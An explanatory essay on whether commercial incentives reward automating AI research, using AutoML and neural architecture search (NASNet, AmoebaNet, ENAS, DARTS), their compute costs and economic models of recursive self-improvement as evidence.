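# Do commercial incentives reward automating AI research? The evidence from AutoML

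## The AI research loop and the parts AutoML set out to automate

Automated machine learning, or AutoML, is software that makes design choices a person would otherwise make when building a machine-learning model, such as how the layers of a neural network connect or how fast the network learns. Researchers have tried to automate network design since at least the late 1980s, according to *Neural Architecture Search*, a survey by White, Safari and colleagues (2022). The idea drew wide attention only after late 2016, when Barret Zoph and Quoc Le of Google described a program that designed networks about as good as those of human experts.

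AI companies now want to automate far more than network design. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) reports that the leading companies aim to automate AI research itself, and that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, expects an automated AI researcher by 2028. AutoML was an earlier and much narrower attempt, and companies have had about ten years to profit from it. What they did with it is therefore limited evidence of how much commercial reason they have to automate their own research.

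### What happens when a network trains

An image classifier is a program that sorts photographs into categories. The standard contest for image classifiers was ImageNet, which gave entrants a million colour images in 1,000 categories to learn from, then tested their programs on other images. *The Deep Learning Revolution and Its Implications for Computer Architecture* (Dean, 2019) reports that the winner's error rate fell from 26% in 2011 to 2.3% in 2017, where an error means that the right category was not among the program's five best guesses. A person who had practised for about 20 hours got just over 5% wrong.

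A neural network of this sort is a long formula containing millions of adjustable numbers, its weights. Pixel values go in and a score for each category comes out. Training usually starts from random weights. The training program feeds in a batch of labelled images and computes the loss, a single number that is larger the worse the guesses are. It then computes the gradient, which gives, for each weight, how steeply the loss would rise or fall if that weight moved a little. The optimizer is the rule that turns gradients into changes to the weights. The simplest one moves each weight a small step downhill:

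$$w \leftarrow w - \eta \, \nabla_w \mathcal{L}_{\text{train}}(w)$$

Here $w$ stands for the weights, $\mathcal{L}_{\text{train}}$ for the loss on the training images and $\eta$ for the learning rate, which sets the step size. Adam, the usual optimizer, also keeps running averages of past gradients and uses them to give each weight its own step size. The program repeats this update many thousands of times.

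Training finds only the weights. Someone has to choose the architecture beforehand, meaning the layers, their sizes and how they connect. Jeff Dean, then head of the Google Brain research group, described this job in a talk (Hart, 2018, *Transcript of Jeff Dean at ScaledML 2018*). An expert might decide, for example, on 17 layers with 3-by-3 convolutions (small filters that slide across the image) in the first, based on prior knowledge and what worked on similar problems. Someone also has to choose the hyperparameters, the settings that training does not learn, such as the learning rate and the batch size (the number of images the program processes before each update).

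### Once around the research loop

AI researchers repeat a cycle, the research loop, in which they choose a question, propose a change, code it, run the experiment, judge the result, and decide what to try next.

Suppose a team finds that most of its image classifier's remaining mistakes are confusions between dog breeds. The team must first decide whether these are worth fixing, or whether customers would rather have a network small enough to run on a phone. If it decides to fix them, someone needs an idea for how. Perhaps the network shrinks the image too early and loses the fine detail of fur and ears, so an extra layer at high resolution might help. An engineer writes and debugs the code, and the experiment runs for hours or days. The team then scores the new network on validation images, which it kept out of training, and tries to work out whether a gain of half a percentage point is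 real or due to the random starting weights. Finally, the team decides whether to develop the idea further, change it or drop it.

Designing a neural network by hand is slow. Le and Zoph (2017) point out in *Using Machine Learning to Explore Neural Network Architecture* that GoogLeNet, a well-known Google image network, took many years of experiment and refinement.

### A search wrapped around a training run

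One part of the research loop, tuning a model, is close to mechanical. In *Taking the Human out of Learning Applications*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2018) describe how people choose a configuration by experience or intuition, check the score, and adjust until the result is good enough or the budget runs out. AutoML replaces the person with a program called the controller. In the talk that Hart transcribed, Dean argued that this is faster, because software can use the results of 50 experiments immediately to propose the next batch, whereas a researcher has to read them first.

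Every AutoML tool faces some version of the same nested problem. An outer search chooses a design, and an inner training run finds out how good it is. White and colleagues write it this way for architectures:

$$\min_{a \in \mathcal{A}} \; \mathcal{L}_{\text{val}}\big(w^*(a),\, a\big) \quad \text{subject to} \quad w^*(a) = \operatorname{argmin}_w \, \mathcal{L}_{\text{train}}(w, a)$$

The right-hand part is ordinary training, which finds the weights $w^*(a)$ that minimise the loss on the training images for a given design $a$. The left-hand part is the search for the design in the search space $\mathcal{A}$, the set of allowed designs, whose trained network has the lowest loss on the validation images. The search uses separate validation images because a large enough network can memorise its training set, so scoring designs on training loss would favour those that memorise well.

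The nesting also explains why AutoML takes so much computation. In the simplest version, every candidate needs a complete training run. Le and Zoph put the number of possible 10-layer networks at about $10^{10}$, which is what ten options per layer would give. At an hour's training each, trying them all would take a single machine over a million years. Practical searches therefore sample a tiny share of the space, and they often score candidates on a proxy task, a smaller experiment whose ranking researchers hope will carry over to the full-size one. They still need a lot of computation. In *Systems and Machine Learning*, the slides of the 2018 talk, Dean (2022) estimated that AutoML techniques can multiply the training computation a project needs by 5 to 1,000.

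The tools differ mainly in what $a$ represents. In neural architecture search, it is the network's structure, and in automated hyperparameter tuning, it is a list of settings. In a learned optimizer, it is the update rule, a neural network that replaces Adam and gets its weights from a compute-intensive outer process called meta-training. In that case, $w^*(a)$ in the inner line of the formula becomes the weights the rule reaches after a set number of steps, and the outer score averages over many training tasks.

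| Tool | What the software chooses | What people still supply |
|---|---|---|
| Neural architecture search | Layers, their sizes and connections | The search space, the data, the training procedure, the score |
| Automated hyperparameter tuning | Learning rate, batch size and similar settings | The architecture, the settings to vary and their ranges, the data, the score |
| Learned optimizers | How gradients become weight changes | The form of the optimizer network, the tasks for meta-training, the score |

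Of the six steps in the loop, AutoML takes over running the experiments, scoring them and a restricted kind of proposing. It does little of the coding, since it mostly assembles parts that engineers have already written, and it doesn't choose the questions. An architecture search could well have found the dog-breed team a more accurate network, but it could not have detected that half the breed labels were wrong. It would have taken speed on a phone into account, which mattered more than accuracy, only if somebody had included speed in the score. Yao and colleagues list problem definition, data collection and deployment among the jobs that stay with people even if AutoML meets all its goals.

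The search space is the less obvious human contribution, and it matters a great deal for judging results. White and colleagues explain that a small space full of hand-picked decisions makes a strong design easy to find, while a large space of primitive parts takes longer to search but leaves room for something new. Most popular spaces borrow heavily from the best hand-made networks. In *Using Evolutionary AutoML to Discover Neural Network Architectures* (2018), Google's researchers credit their record-setting image networks partly to the "sophisticated building blocks and good initial conditions" that they had provided. A search that starts with these advantages builds on years of expert work.

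### What Google promised, and what the press heard

Google began promoting the idea of AutoML publicly before it had a product. At a conference in January 2017, Dean asked, "Can we eliminate the need for a lot of machine-learning expertise?" (MIT Technology Review, *AI Software Learns to Make AI Software*, 2017). That May, Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, presented AutoML at the company's developer conference, describing the candidate networks as "little baby neural nets" that another network searches through to find the best (ScienceAlert, 2017). In a post on the company blog, *Making AI work for everyone*, Pichai wrote that in three to five years AutoML might let hundreds of thousands of developers design networks for their own needs, which only a few PhDs could do at the time.

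The results behind this were real but small in scale. Le and Zoph reported networks that matched the best human designs on two widely used test sets, CIFAR-10 (small images) and Penn Treebank (English text). Six months later, in *AutoML for large scale image classification and object detection*, Zoph, Vasudevan and colleagues (2017) conceded that those first results were limited to small academic datasets, and moved on to ImageNet.

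Dean's best-known version came in the 2018 talk. One slide gave the current recipe as "Solution = ML expertise + data + computation". On the next, Dean asked whether it could become "data + 100X computation", followed by three question marks, and clearly hoped the answer was yes. The reasoning was about potential customers. According to the estimate in Hart's transcript, perhaps 10,000 organisations were using machine learning in real products, while 10 million had suitable data. Experts were scarce, and Google had computers to rent. In January 2018 the company had already announced Cloud AutoML, a service for firms with little expertise.

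The human whom Dean wanted "out of the loop" was mostly the specialist whom a retailer or hospital could not hire. For the most part, Google was not proposing to replace its own researchers. Pichai came closer to that larger claim when he wrote, in an email quoted in MIT Technology Review's *Why Google's CEO Is Excited About Automating Artificial Intelligence*, that the work "could accelerate the whole field". The article's reporter asked Le and Zoph whether they were putting themselves out of a job, and they laughed. The article also tied the project to Google's attempt to catch up with Amazon and Microsoft in cloud computing.

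Much of the press described AutoML in grander terms. ScienceAlert called it "essentially teaching AI to teach itself". Futurism's *Google's AutoML* (2017) repeated Pichai's story that the team joked about "AI inception", and it imagined each advance producing better tools for the next. Tom's Hardware's *Google's AutoML AI Won't Destroy The World (Yet)* half-jokingly raised the singularity, the idea of AI building smarter AI until progress accelerates out of control, but concluded that Google's actual plan was to make machine learning easier for companies to adopt. The New York Times was more careful. Its article *Building A.I. that can build A.I.* (Metz, 2017) said Google might soon "partly take the humans out" of building AI systems.

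The idea behind the excitement is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design and build more capable successors, which then do the same. *Human-Steered Recursive Improvement in a Month-Long Virtual Cell Research Campaign* (2026) counts improvement as recursive when it reaches the means of improving, so that gains can compound. Google's 2017 system fails this test. Its controller got better at proposing networks during a search, but the search produced an image classifier, which cannot design a better controller. Learned optimizers come closest to passing, because a rule for training networks can in principle train the network that holds the next rule.

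Chen, Wang and Qu (2026), in *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, offer a finer scale based on who checks each improvement. At one end, a person reviews every change. At the other, the system generates, validates and applies its own changes with no human review, which they call closing the loop. In between, changes are scored automatically, while people audit the outcome and control what is deployed. AutoML falls in the middle, as does nearly all the work in their survey of 1,250 papers from 2024 to 2026. They also find that people are still involved in choosing the research direction, a step AutoML never addressed.

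### Adoption, return and abandonment

The research literature is a poor guide to whether AutoML was profitable for companies. White and colleagues count over 1,000 papers on architecture search in about two years, a sign of how much the subject interested researchers. But a lab has adopted a tool only if it uses it in its own research or products, and citations do not establish that, however many there are.

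The return on a search is its gain over the best alternative that needs little compute, and this comparison matters more than the headline result. Suppose a search cuts a classifier's error from 5% to 4% and uses as much compute as 1,000 training runs. If drawing 20 designs at random from the same search space and keeping the best could reach 4.1%, then the search itself added only a tenth of a percentage point for 980 extra runs, and the rest of the improvement is due to the people who designed the search space.

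Abandonment means that a company withdraws support for a tool or stops using it. A company has to tell customers when it closes a product, so those cases are easy to find, but companies usually drop internal tools without announcing it. Chen and colleagues warn that outsiders see what the leading labs do only through what the labs publish. If a lab publishes nothing about a tool, it may have stopped using it, or it may be keeping a profitable method to itself.

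Even when a company has clearly abandoned a tool, the reason may be unclear. A tool is worth keeping if the improvement it brings, multiplied by the value of that improvement to the business, exceeds the cost of running it. Disuse suggests that the tool failed this test, but not why. The incentive may be weak because better designs are worth little to the company. Or better designs may be worth a lot, but the tool finds too few of them or costs too much to run, in which case companies might readily adopt a better tool. In 2017, people close to the work favored the second explanation. Yoshua Bengio of the University of Montreal, who had explored learning to learn in the 1990s, told MIT Technology Review that the method needed too much computing power to be a practical way to relieve experts of work. Otkrist Gupta of MIT said in the same article that companies had plenty of motive to make it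 practical.

A company's later behaviour can help show whether it wanted what an unused tool produces. If it still ignores the tool after the cost has fallen a thousandfold, it probably did not much want the result. A company that drops the tool but then spends more on another way to get the same result clearly did want it. Architecture search can also go unused because it has already succeeded, since a good design needs to be found only once and anyone can then copy it without repeating the search.

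## What a company gains and pays when it automates its own research

A company that builds a tool to do part of its own AI research can gain in two ways. The tool may reduce the computing that the company needs, and it may put the company's models ahead of its rivals' for a while. In return, the company pays for the search's computing and for the people who build and run it. For one improvement, over its useful life:

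$$\text{Net return} = g \cdot D + m \cdot T - K - E$$

Here $g$ is the fraction of computing that the improvement saves, and $D$ is the spending that the saving applies to. Each month of lead over rivals brings a profit of $m$, and the lead lasts $T$ months. $K$ is the cost of computing for the search, and $E$ is the cost of staff.

A hypothetical company spends $2 million on a search, including staff, and finds a design that needs 2% less computing to train an equally good model. The design brings no profit from being ahead, so $m$ is zero. The company breaks even if it spends $100 million on the training that the design affects. If it spends $20 million, it saves $0.4 million and loses $1.6 million overall. If it spends $10 billion, it saves $200 million, a hundred times what the search cost.

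The search costs the same however many training runs use the design. The economist Kenneth Arrow treated this as a general property of inventions in *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention* (1962). In Arrow's simplest case, an inventor finds a way to cut the unit cost of a good in a competitive industry, and can charge producers up to the whole saving on every unit they sell. The incentive is the saving per unit times output, which corresponds to $g \cdot D$. So growth in a company's computing bill can turn a negligible incentive into a very large one, even if the tool has not improved. An AutoML tool that wasn't worth using in 2018 might be worth using now for the same company.

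Searches can also fail. If only one in ten finds the 2% saving, the break-even point in the example rises to $1 billion, but the company with the $10 billion bill still saves, on average, ten times what it spends on searching. Arrow thought that risk generally discourages invention, but least in large corporations with many small projects, because they act as their own insurers.

$D$ is often smaller than it looks. A better image classifier doesn't reduce the cost of training language models, and a saving on a small proxy task counts only if it holds at full size. $K$ can be larger than it looks, because the chips used in the search should be priced at the value of their best alternative use. For a company with idle chips, the search costs little more than the electricity. A company that is short of chips gives up another use, such as training a larger model, which may be worth much more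 than the chips' rental price. But savings are also more valuable to such a company, because it can use the freed chips immediately.

All of this is private value, the gain to the company that pays. The social value of an improvement also includes what rivals gain by copying it and what users gain from cheaper or better models, but excludes any profit the company takes from a competitor.

### When rivals can copy the result

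Arrow argued that inventors struggle to profit from their inventions because information costs little to reproduce. Using an invention in a product reveals at least part of it, and employees take what they know to their next employer. Patents help only partly because it is hard to define where one idea ends and a similar one begins. Neural network designs are especially easy to copy when their inventors publish them, as Google's researchers did.

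Copying shortens $T$ and can also reduce $g \cdot D$. A rival that waits for the paper gets the same $g$ without paying $K$. If all the rivals cut their costs by the same 2% and then compete on price, the saving goes to their customers. Society is better off, but the company that paid for the search may gain nothing.

For these reasons, and because research is risky, Arrow expected private companies to invest too little in it. He expected the shortfall to be worst for basic research, whose results are useful mainly for doing more research, because their value is the hardest to estimate and charge for. A tool for automating research is somewhat like basic research in this respect. Arrow also found that the inventor's share of the benefit tends to fall as the invention gets bigger. With perfect royalties, the inventor collects the whole benefit of a modest cost reduction, but a drastic reduction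 lowers the product's price, so consumers keep part of the benefit.

A company can also keep its methods secret, and then $T$ depends on how quickly rivals find something as good. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (Zhang, Zhang and Xu, 2026) measured this with weekly data from OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers buy access to models from many companies. After its launch period, the typical frontier model loses half its share of revenue in 12 weeks and 96% of it in a year. Newer models from rivals take about four fifths of what it loses.

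A company's methods, data and infrastructure hold their value longer than a single model does, because the company carries them over into its next models. Zhang and colleagues find that when a release puts a developer ahead of the other leading developers, the lead shrinks by about 40 to 50% a year. If profit shrinks at the same rate as the lead, the total profit from the lead equals 17 to 24 months of profit at the initial rate. The same calculation gives less than four months for a single model. An improvement that a company can use in every later model therefore has a much longer $T$ than one that helps a single release.

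These figures come from buyers who can switch models by changing one line of code, and large corporate customers probably move more slowly. They are also shares of a fast-growing market, so a model's share can fall much further than its revenue. The typical frontier model still on sale after a year earned only 8% less on OpenRouter than it had after launch. If the market had grown only as fast as the largest developers' revenue, that model's share would have fallen by 67 to 78%.

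Private and social value differ most in the term $m \cdot T$. Some of the profit from a lead comes from business taken from rivals, which doesn't benefit society, but users often get more value from a better model than they pay for. Zhang and colleagues estimate that the first effect is about three quarters the size of the second. On their preferred assumptions about pricing, a small improvement in capability would be worth about 17% more to society than to the developer. Developers would then invest slightly too little in better models. But the estimate covers only buyers and sellers, so it leaves out accidents, misuse and any other harm to third parties.

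### Saving on researchers or on computing

The British economist John Hicks argued in 1932 that when an input becomes relatively expensive, inventors look for ways to use less of it. *Localized and Biased Technologies* (Acemoglu, 2014) describes how economists formalised this idea in the 1960s. In their models, a firm can make its labour or its other inputs more productive, but faster progress on one means slower progress on the other. The firm weighs each by its share of costs. If wages are a third of costs, making labour 3% more productive saves about 1% of total costs, while doing the same for everything else saves about 2%.

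Acemoglu objects that firms in these models cut their costs as fast as they can at each moment, when they should care about profits over time. In Acemoglu's own theory, set out in *Directed Technical Change* (2001), high prices draw invention towards scarce inputs, while market size draws it towards abundant ones. Both forces plausibly act on AI companies. Top researchers are so scarce that Meta reportedly offered some of them signing bonuses of $100 million, according to Transformer's article *When AI starts writing itself*. But the companies also run enormous numbers of chips, and any improvement that gets more out of one chip applies to all of them.

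A small percentage saving is worth more on an input that takes up more of the research budget. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) shows that if a company divides its budget efficiently, 1% more of an input raises research output by 1% times that input's share of the budget. Otherwise, the company could get more research for the same money by shifting spending between inputs. The paper cites an estimate that researchers' salaries made up about a third of the cost of training models. In ordinary American R&D, labour makes up about 70% of spending, according to a National Science Foundation figure cited in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025).

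Suppose a lab spends $1 billion a year on researchers and $2 billion on computing. It would save $100 million if software did a tenth of the researchers' work for free, and $200 million if the lab got the same results with a tenth less computing. Replacing every researcher would save less than a third of the budget, because the software that replaced them would need computing too.

Jeff Dean hoped to replace expertise with computation. That could be a good trade for a retailer that can't hire an expert at any price. But a lab that already has the experts, and spends twice as much on chips as on them, would be spending more on chips to save on experts, who are the smaller expense. In such a lab, an architecture search has to recover its cost through the computing that its designs save later.

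However, cost shares are a poor guide to the effects of a change as large as AI that can do a researcher's whole job. Such AI would save wages, but it would also let a company do far more research. The leading companies employ thousands of researchers. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) estimates that one leading developer's chips could run the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers, if those systems cost about as much to run as today's.

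The value of the extra labour depends on how well it can substitute for chips. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, which is high when one input can easily replace another. Suppose a lab's research labour grows a hundredfold while its chips stay the same, and labour initially makes up a third of costs. In the standard formula, research output grows 16-fold if the elasticity is 2, about 4.6-fold if it is 1, and only 1.5-fold if it is 0.5.

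The elasticity of substitution between labour and computing in AI research, which measures how easily one can replace the other, is still uncertain. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated it from data on four leading AI firms between 2014 and 2024. In their main model, the two appear to replace each other easily. In a second model, which accounts for the growing size of frontier experiments, the elasticity is close to zero, so extra researchers are worth almost nothing without extra chips. They acknowledge that the data on research computing and wages are limited.

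Research tasks can similarly delay one another. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models a developer that divides its staff and chips among many interdependent research tasks. In this model, better AI does more work per chip and reduces the share of tasks that only people can do. A faster architecture search provides only the first benefit. If researchers still have to choose the questions and find the mislabelled data, those tasks soon limit the pace of research.

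### The case for automating other work first

A company might earn more by automating other work, even if automating research is profitable. Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* makes this argument against the heads of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, who have all described faster science as a main benefit of AI.

According to the article, American labour productivity grew by about 1.9% a year between 1988 and 2022. Private and public R&D each contributed about 0.2 percentage points, or about a fifth of the growth between them. Investment in equipment and other capital explains about half, and the rest comes from factors such as better management and learning on the job. The United States also spends about 20 times as much on labour in general as on R&D labour. If AI can do people's work, automating work across the economy would therefore be worth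 more than automating R&D alone.

Most of the economic growth that research produces benefits people other than the firm that paid for it, so the firm has less reason to use AI for research. Epoch AI concludes that AI companies will make more money from systems that browse the web, operate business software and do ordinary office work than from systems that assist scientists.

Third, they argue that by the time AI can do everything a medical scientist does, it will also be able to do most other jobs. They list 14 tasks that medical scientists do and judge that only six can be done by abstract reasoning alone. The others involve handling samples, using equipment or managing long projects.

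The growth figures measure social value and cover every kind of R&D, from drugs to farm machinery. They may well be right about where most of AI's benefit to the economy will come from, but an AI company can't use them to judge whether a 2% saving on its own training bill is worth having. The company itself keeps that saving, at least until competition pushes prices down. The point about timing is also weaker for AI research than for medicine, because AI researchers do nearly all their work on computers. Cunningham and colleagues report that the latest models generally do better on optimisation problems than people given 8 to 40 hours, but still do badly at complex debugging.

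The argument is strongest as a claim about $K$. If a company can earn more by using its chips and engineers to automate office work, then using them to automate research costs it more than their market price. A company with plenty of chips and engineers can do both, but few AI companies have chips to spare.

The goals of serving customers and automating research also overlap. Programming accounts for half of the use that OpenRouter sorts into categories, and it is a large part of AI research too. Even a company that builds a coding agent only to sell it has already paid most of the cost of building a research assistant, so any research benefit comes at little additional cost.

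### Leads that last and gains that compound

National growth statistics also leave out competition between companies. If one AI company takes a customer from another, its profit rises even if the economy doesn't grow. Transformer reports that companies "stand to gain a decisive advantage by automating first", which gives them a strong motive to remove people from research. In the formula, this is a large $m \cdot T$.

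Secrecy could make $T$ longer. Tom Davidson of Forethought, a research nonprofit, told Transformer that once internal AI systems drive most of a company's progress, the company may prefer to keep its best models to itself. According to the 2025 article, secrecy had a financial downside at the time, because a company's valuation depended on investors believing it was ahead.

The other reason to expect a larger private return than Epoch AI's argument suggests is that improvements can compound. In the formula, each improvement is a one-off. But if an improvement also makes the research system better, the next one costs less to find. Google's architecture search did not improve its own controller, so Google could not gain this return from it.

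Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, use a toy example to show how automated research could slow down or speed up. One AI researcher writes one paper a month, and two papers are enough to double the efficiency of the software. After two months, the same chips can therefore run two AI researchers. But ideas get harder to find, so each doubling takes more papers than the last. If it takes three times as many, the doublings take 2, 3 and 4.5 months, and progress slows. If it takes only 1.5 times as many, they take 2 months, then 1.5, then just over 1, and efficiency in the model becomes infinite after eight months, though physical limits would stop it at some point in reality.

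The dividing line is whether each doubling needs more or less than twice the work of the one before. Eth and Davidson express this as $r$, the number of times software doubles when the total research ever done on it doubles. Each doubling then takes $2^{1/r-1}$ times as long as the last:

| $r$ | Length of each doubling compared with the last | Result with fixed hardware |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 35% longer | Progress slows |
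| 1 | The same | Steady exponential growth |
| 3 | 37% shorter | Progress accelerates |

Past data on image recognition give an $r$ of about 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.8 to 2.4. Eth and Davidson raise the range to between 1 and 4 after including other kinds of software improvement. But researchers made all that progress while their supply of chips was growing quickly. If the number of chips were fixed, they estimate that $r$ would be between 0.5 and 2, a range that includes values above and below 1, the threshold for a runaway acceleration. They put the chance of a runaway acceleration under those conditions at 30 to 60%. The months needed to train each new model could also be an obstacle, though they think this would more likely delay the acceleration than prevent it.

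Researchers at Epoch AI are more doubtful, mainly because experiments need computing power. Computing for AI experiments and the efficiency of AI software have both grown three- to fourfold a year, and they take this as a sign that progress needs chips as well as researchers. In American manufacturing, the elasticity of substitution between labour and capital is about 0.7. They calculate that if AI research is similar, a software-only acceleration would die out before efficiency had improved tenfold. Davidson told Transformer that limited computing was the strongest objection to the idea. The disagreement is mostly about how much clever researchers can achieve with small or well-chosen experiments, and existing data cannot resolve it.

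Cunningham and colleagues tried to measure how strong the feedback is now. They use the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks to place models on a common scale. For progress to accelerate without more people or chips, a one-point rise in the index would have to make AI research at least 15% more productive. They roughly estimate that each point has raised productivity by 9% since coding agents appeared, and that this figure is rising.

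A company can profit from compounding well below that threshold. At 9% against 15%, each gain in research productivity eventually produces another about 0.6 times as large. If the strength of the feedback stayed constant, a permanent 1% improvement would grow to about 2.5% in the long run. A company that counted only the first 1% would undervalue its research tools by more than half.

In a second loop, better models bring in revenue, which buys more chips, which help to make better models. Cunningham and colleagues consider it obvious that this is already happening inside individual AI companies. How much a company can reinvest depends on how much of the gain it keeps, and they cite evidence that chatbot users get considerably more value from the products than the companies earn in revenue. Rivals who copy each improvement take a further share of the gain. Compounding therefore adds most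 to a company's own return when it can use several rounds of improvement before rivals catch up with the first.

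## How neural architecture search works and what it costs

Neural architecture search is a good place to start estimating the costs and gains of automated research, because its inventors usually published how many chips they used and for how long. White and colleagues divide a search into three parts: the search space, a strategy that decides which design to try next, and a scoring method that estimates how good each design is. Scoring takes most of the computing, so researchers later reduced the total mainly by finding scoring methods that need less of it.

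### The first large search

Zoph and Le (2016), in *Neural Architecture Search with Reinforcement Learning*, treated an architecture as a list of choices. The list gives the height, width and number of the filters in the first layer, then the same for the second layer, and so on. Their controller was itself a small neural network, which wrote the list one item at a time. In the image experiments, it chose filter heights and widths from 1, 3, 5 and 7, and it also chose which earlier layers each layer should take as input. Each round had four steps:

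1. The controller writes out an architecture, drawing each choice at random from its current probabilities.
2. A GPU, the usual chip for AI training, trains that network for 50 passes through 45,000 CIFAR-10 images.
3. The program measures the network's accuracy on another 5,000 images. The cube of this accuracy is the reward, which stretches the differences between good networks.
4. The controller changes its probabilities in the light of the reward.

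Step 4 can't use ordinary gradients, because accuracy doesn't change smoothly when a layer goes from 36 filters to 48. Zoph and Le used reinforcement learning, which needs only the reward, and moved the controller's weights $\theta$ in this direction:

$$\frac{1}{m} \sum_{k=1}^{m} \sum_{t=1}^{T} \nabla_{\theta} \log P(a_t \mid a_{t-1}, \ldots, a_1; \theta)\,(R_k - b)$$

Here $a_t$ is the $t$-th choice on the list, $R_k$ is the reward of the $k$-th network in a batch of $m$, and $b$ is a running average of earlier rewards. The update makes every choice that produced a network more likely if the network's reward is above that average, and less likely if it is below.

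The search trained 800 networks at a time on 800 GPUs, and 12,800 in total. It took 28 days, according to a later paper from the same group, Zoph, Vasudevan and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Transferable Architectures for Scalable Image Recognition*. That makes 22,400 GPU-days, or about 61 years on a single chip. (A footnote in the later paper calls the total "GPU-hours", which must be a slip.)

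The search roughly matched the best human designs, with some human help at the end. Its best network had an error rate of 4.47% on CIFAR-10, against 3.74% for DenseNet, a leading hand-designed network. Zoph and Le then added 40 filters to every layer by hand, which brought the error down to 3.65%. They had also tuned the learning rate and other settings after the search. Another version of DenseNet still did better, at 3.46%, using a type of layer that Zoph and Le had not included.

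A second search, for a network that predicts the next word in English text, seemed more clearly successful. It reached a perplexity of 62.4 on Penn Treebank, where the previous best was 66.0. Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about the next word, so lower is better. But in 2017 other researchers reached 57.3 with the LSTM, a design from 1997, largely by training it better. A company that paid for this search would have held the lead for less than a year.

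### Searching for a small part and repeating it

Running the same search on ImageNet would have taken far more computation, since ImageNet has many more images and they are larger. Zoph and colleagues avoided this by searching for a cell, a small group of layers, on CIFAR-10. They then stacked more copies of the cell to build an ImageNet network, which they called NASNet. Many hand-designed networks already repeated a block in this way.

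NASNet has two kinds of cell. The normal cell keeps the image the same size, and the reduction cell halves its height and width. Each cell contains five blocks, and each block requires five choices: two inputs, an operation to apply to each, and a way to combine the results. The researchers supplied 13 operations that were already common in published networks. They also fixed the overall layout, so the controller made only 50 choices across the two cells. Even so, White and colleagues put the number of possible designs at $10^{35}$.

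The search trained 20,000 networks for 20 passes each and took four days on 500 GPUs, or 2,000 GPU-days. The largest NASNet classified 82.7% of ImageNet's test images correctly with its first guess. That was 1.2 percentage points better than the best published hand-designed network, and NASNet used 28% less arithmetic. SENet, a hand-designed network that was unpublished at the time, matched NASNet's accuracy but needed almost twice as much arithmetic. Among networks small enough for phones, NASNet scored 74.0%, compared with 70.9% for the best hand-designed network.

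A 28% reduction in the arithmetic needed for each image would be valuable to a company that classifies billions of them, but less arithmetic doesn't always mean a shorter running time. *Automated Deep Learning*, a 2021 survey, reports criticism that search spaces like NASNet's are bloated because their networks contain many parallel paths, which slow them down in use.

*Regularized Evolution for Image Classifier Architecture Search* (Real, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2018) kept NASNet's search space but replaced the controller with an evolutionary algorithm. The algorithm starts with a population of 100 random networks. In each cycle, it picks 25 networks from the population at random, copies the most accurate one, changes one connection or operation in the copy, and trains it. The copy then replaces the oldest network in the population.

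Removing the oldest network rather than the worst keeps the search from favoring designs that scored well by luck. A mediocre design can score well once because of its random starting weights, and if only the worst networks were removed, it would stay in the population and produce many descendants. When every network is eventually removed, a design survives only if new copies of it also train well.

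This search also trained 20,000 networks and took about seven days on 450 GPUs, or about 3,150 GPU-days. The GPUs were an older model than NASNet's, so the higher figure doesn't mean evolution is less efficient. The resulting network, AmoebaNet-A, scored 82.8% on ImageNet at about the same size as NASNet, and 83.9% when the researchers made it about five times larger.

Real and colleagues also ran evolution, reinforcement learning and random search five times each under identical conditions. Evolution improved fastest at first, but reinforcement learning caught up by the end, and both beat random search. In the NASNet experiments by Zoph and colleagues, the best design from reinforcement learning was over a percentage point better than the best random one after brief training. They still found random search hard to beat, and thought this was partly because they had constructed the search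 space well.

### Sharing weights between candidates

All these searches trained thousands of networks, recorded their accuracy and threw away the weights. *Efficient Neural Architecture Search via Parameter Sharing* (Pham, Guan and colleagues, 2018) introduced ENAS, a method that reuses the weights instead. Every candidate in ENAS is a path through one large network that contains all the options, so two candidates that use the same filter in the same place share its weights.

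ENAS alternates between two phases. In the first, it updates the shared weights over one pass through the training images, using paths that the controller picks. In the second, it fixes the weights and trains the controller, rewarding it for a path's accuracy on a small batch of validation images. Scoring a candidate therefore takes a moment rather than hours. At the end, ENAS trains only the winning design from scratch.

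The search took less than 16 hours on one GPU, less than a thousandth of the computing used for NASNet. The network it found had an error rate of 2.89% on CIFAR-10, compared with 2.65% for NASNet. Both networks were trained with cutout, which blanks out a patch of each training image.

But sharing weights makes the scores less reliable. *Understanding Neural Architecture Search Techniques* (2019) points out that sharing stops any single architecture from reaching its best performance, because the weights that suit it may not suit the others. A design may therefore score well just because shared weights hurt its performance less than they hurt that of other designs.

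### DARTS: a mixture in place of a choice

Liu, Simonyan and Yang (2018), in *DARTS*, removed the controller as well. The name is short for differentiable architecture search. During the search, each connection in a cell applies all the candidate operations at once and adds up the results in varying proportions:

$$\bar{o}(x) = \sum_{o \in \mathcal{O}} \frac{\exp(\alpha_o)}{\sum_{o' \in \mathcal{O}} \exp(\alpha_{o'})}\; o(x)$$

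Here $x$ is the input, $\mathcal{O}$ is the set of candidate operations, and $\alpha_o$ is an adjustable score for operation $o$. The fraction, known as a softmax, turns the scores into shares that add up to 1. For example, scores of 1, 0 and 0 become shares of 58%, 21% and 21%.

The shares change smoothly with the scores, so gradients can now improve the architecture as well as the weights. DARTS alternates between updating the weights $w$ on training images and updating the scores $\alpha$ on validation images. In principle, each change to $\alpha$ would require training the network to completion again. DARTS takes a single training step of size $\xi$ instead, and uses this gradient for the architecture:

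$$\nabla_\alpha \, \mathcal{L}_{\text{val}}\big(w - \xi \, \nabla_w \mathcal{L}_{\text{train}}(w, \alpha),\; \alpha\big)$$

When the search ends, DARTS keeps only the operation with the largest share on each connection and drops the weaker connections. The remaining network is then trained from scratch.

The search can choose the wrong operation because it evaluates a mixture that the final network won't use. In the example above, the final network keeps the first operation and drops the other two, which made up 42% of the mixture. The first operation may have received its share because it complemented the other two, and one of them might have worked better alone. Liu and colleagues acknowledged that this gap between the mixture and the final design could hurt the method.

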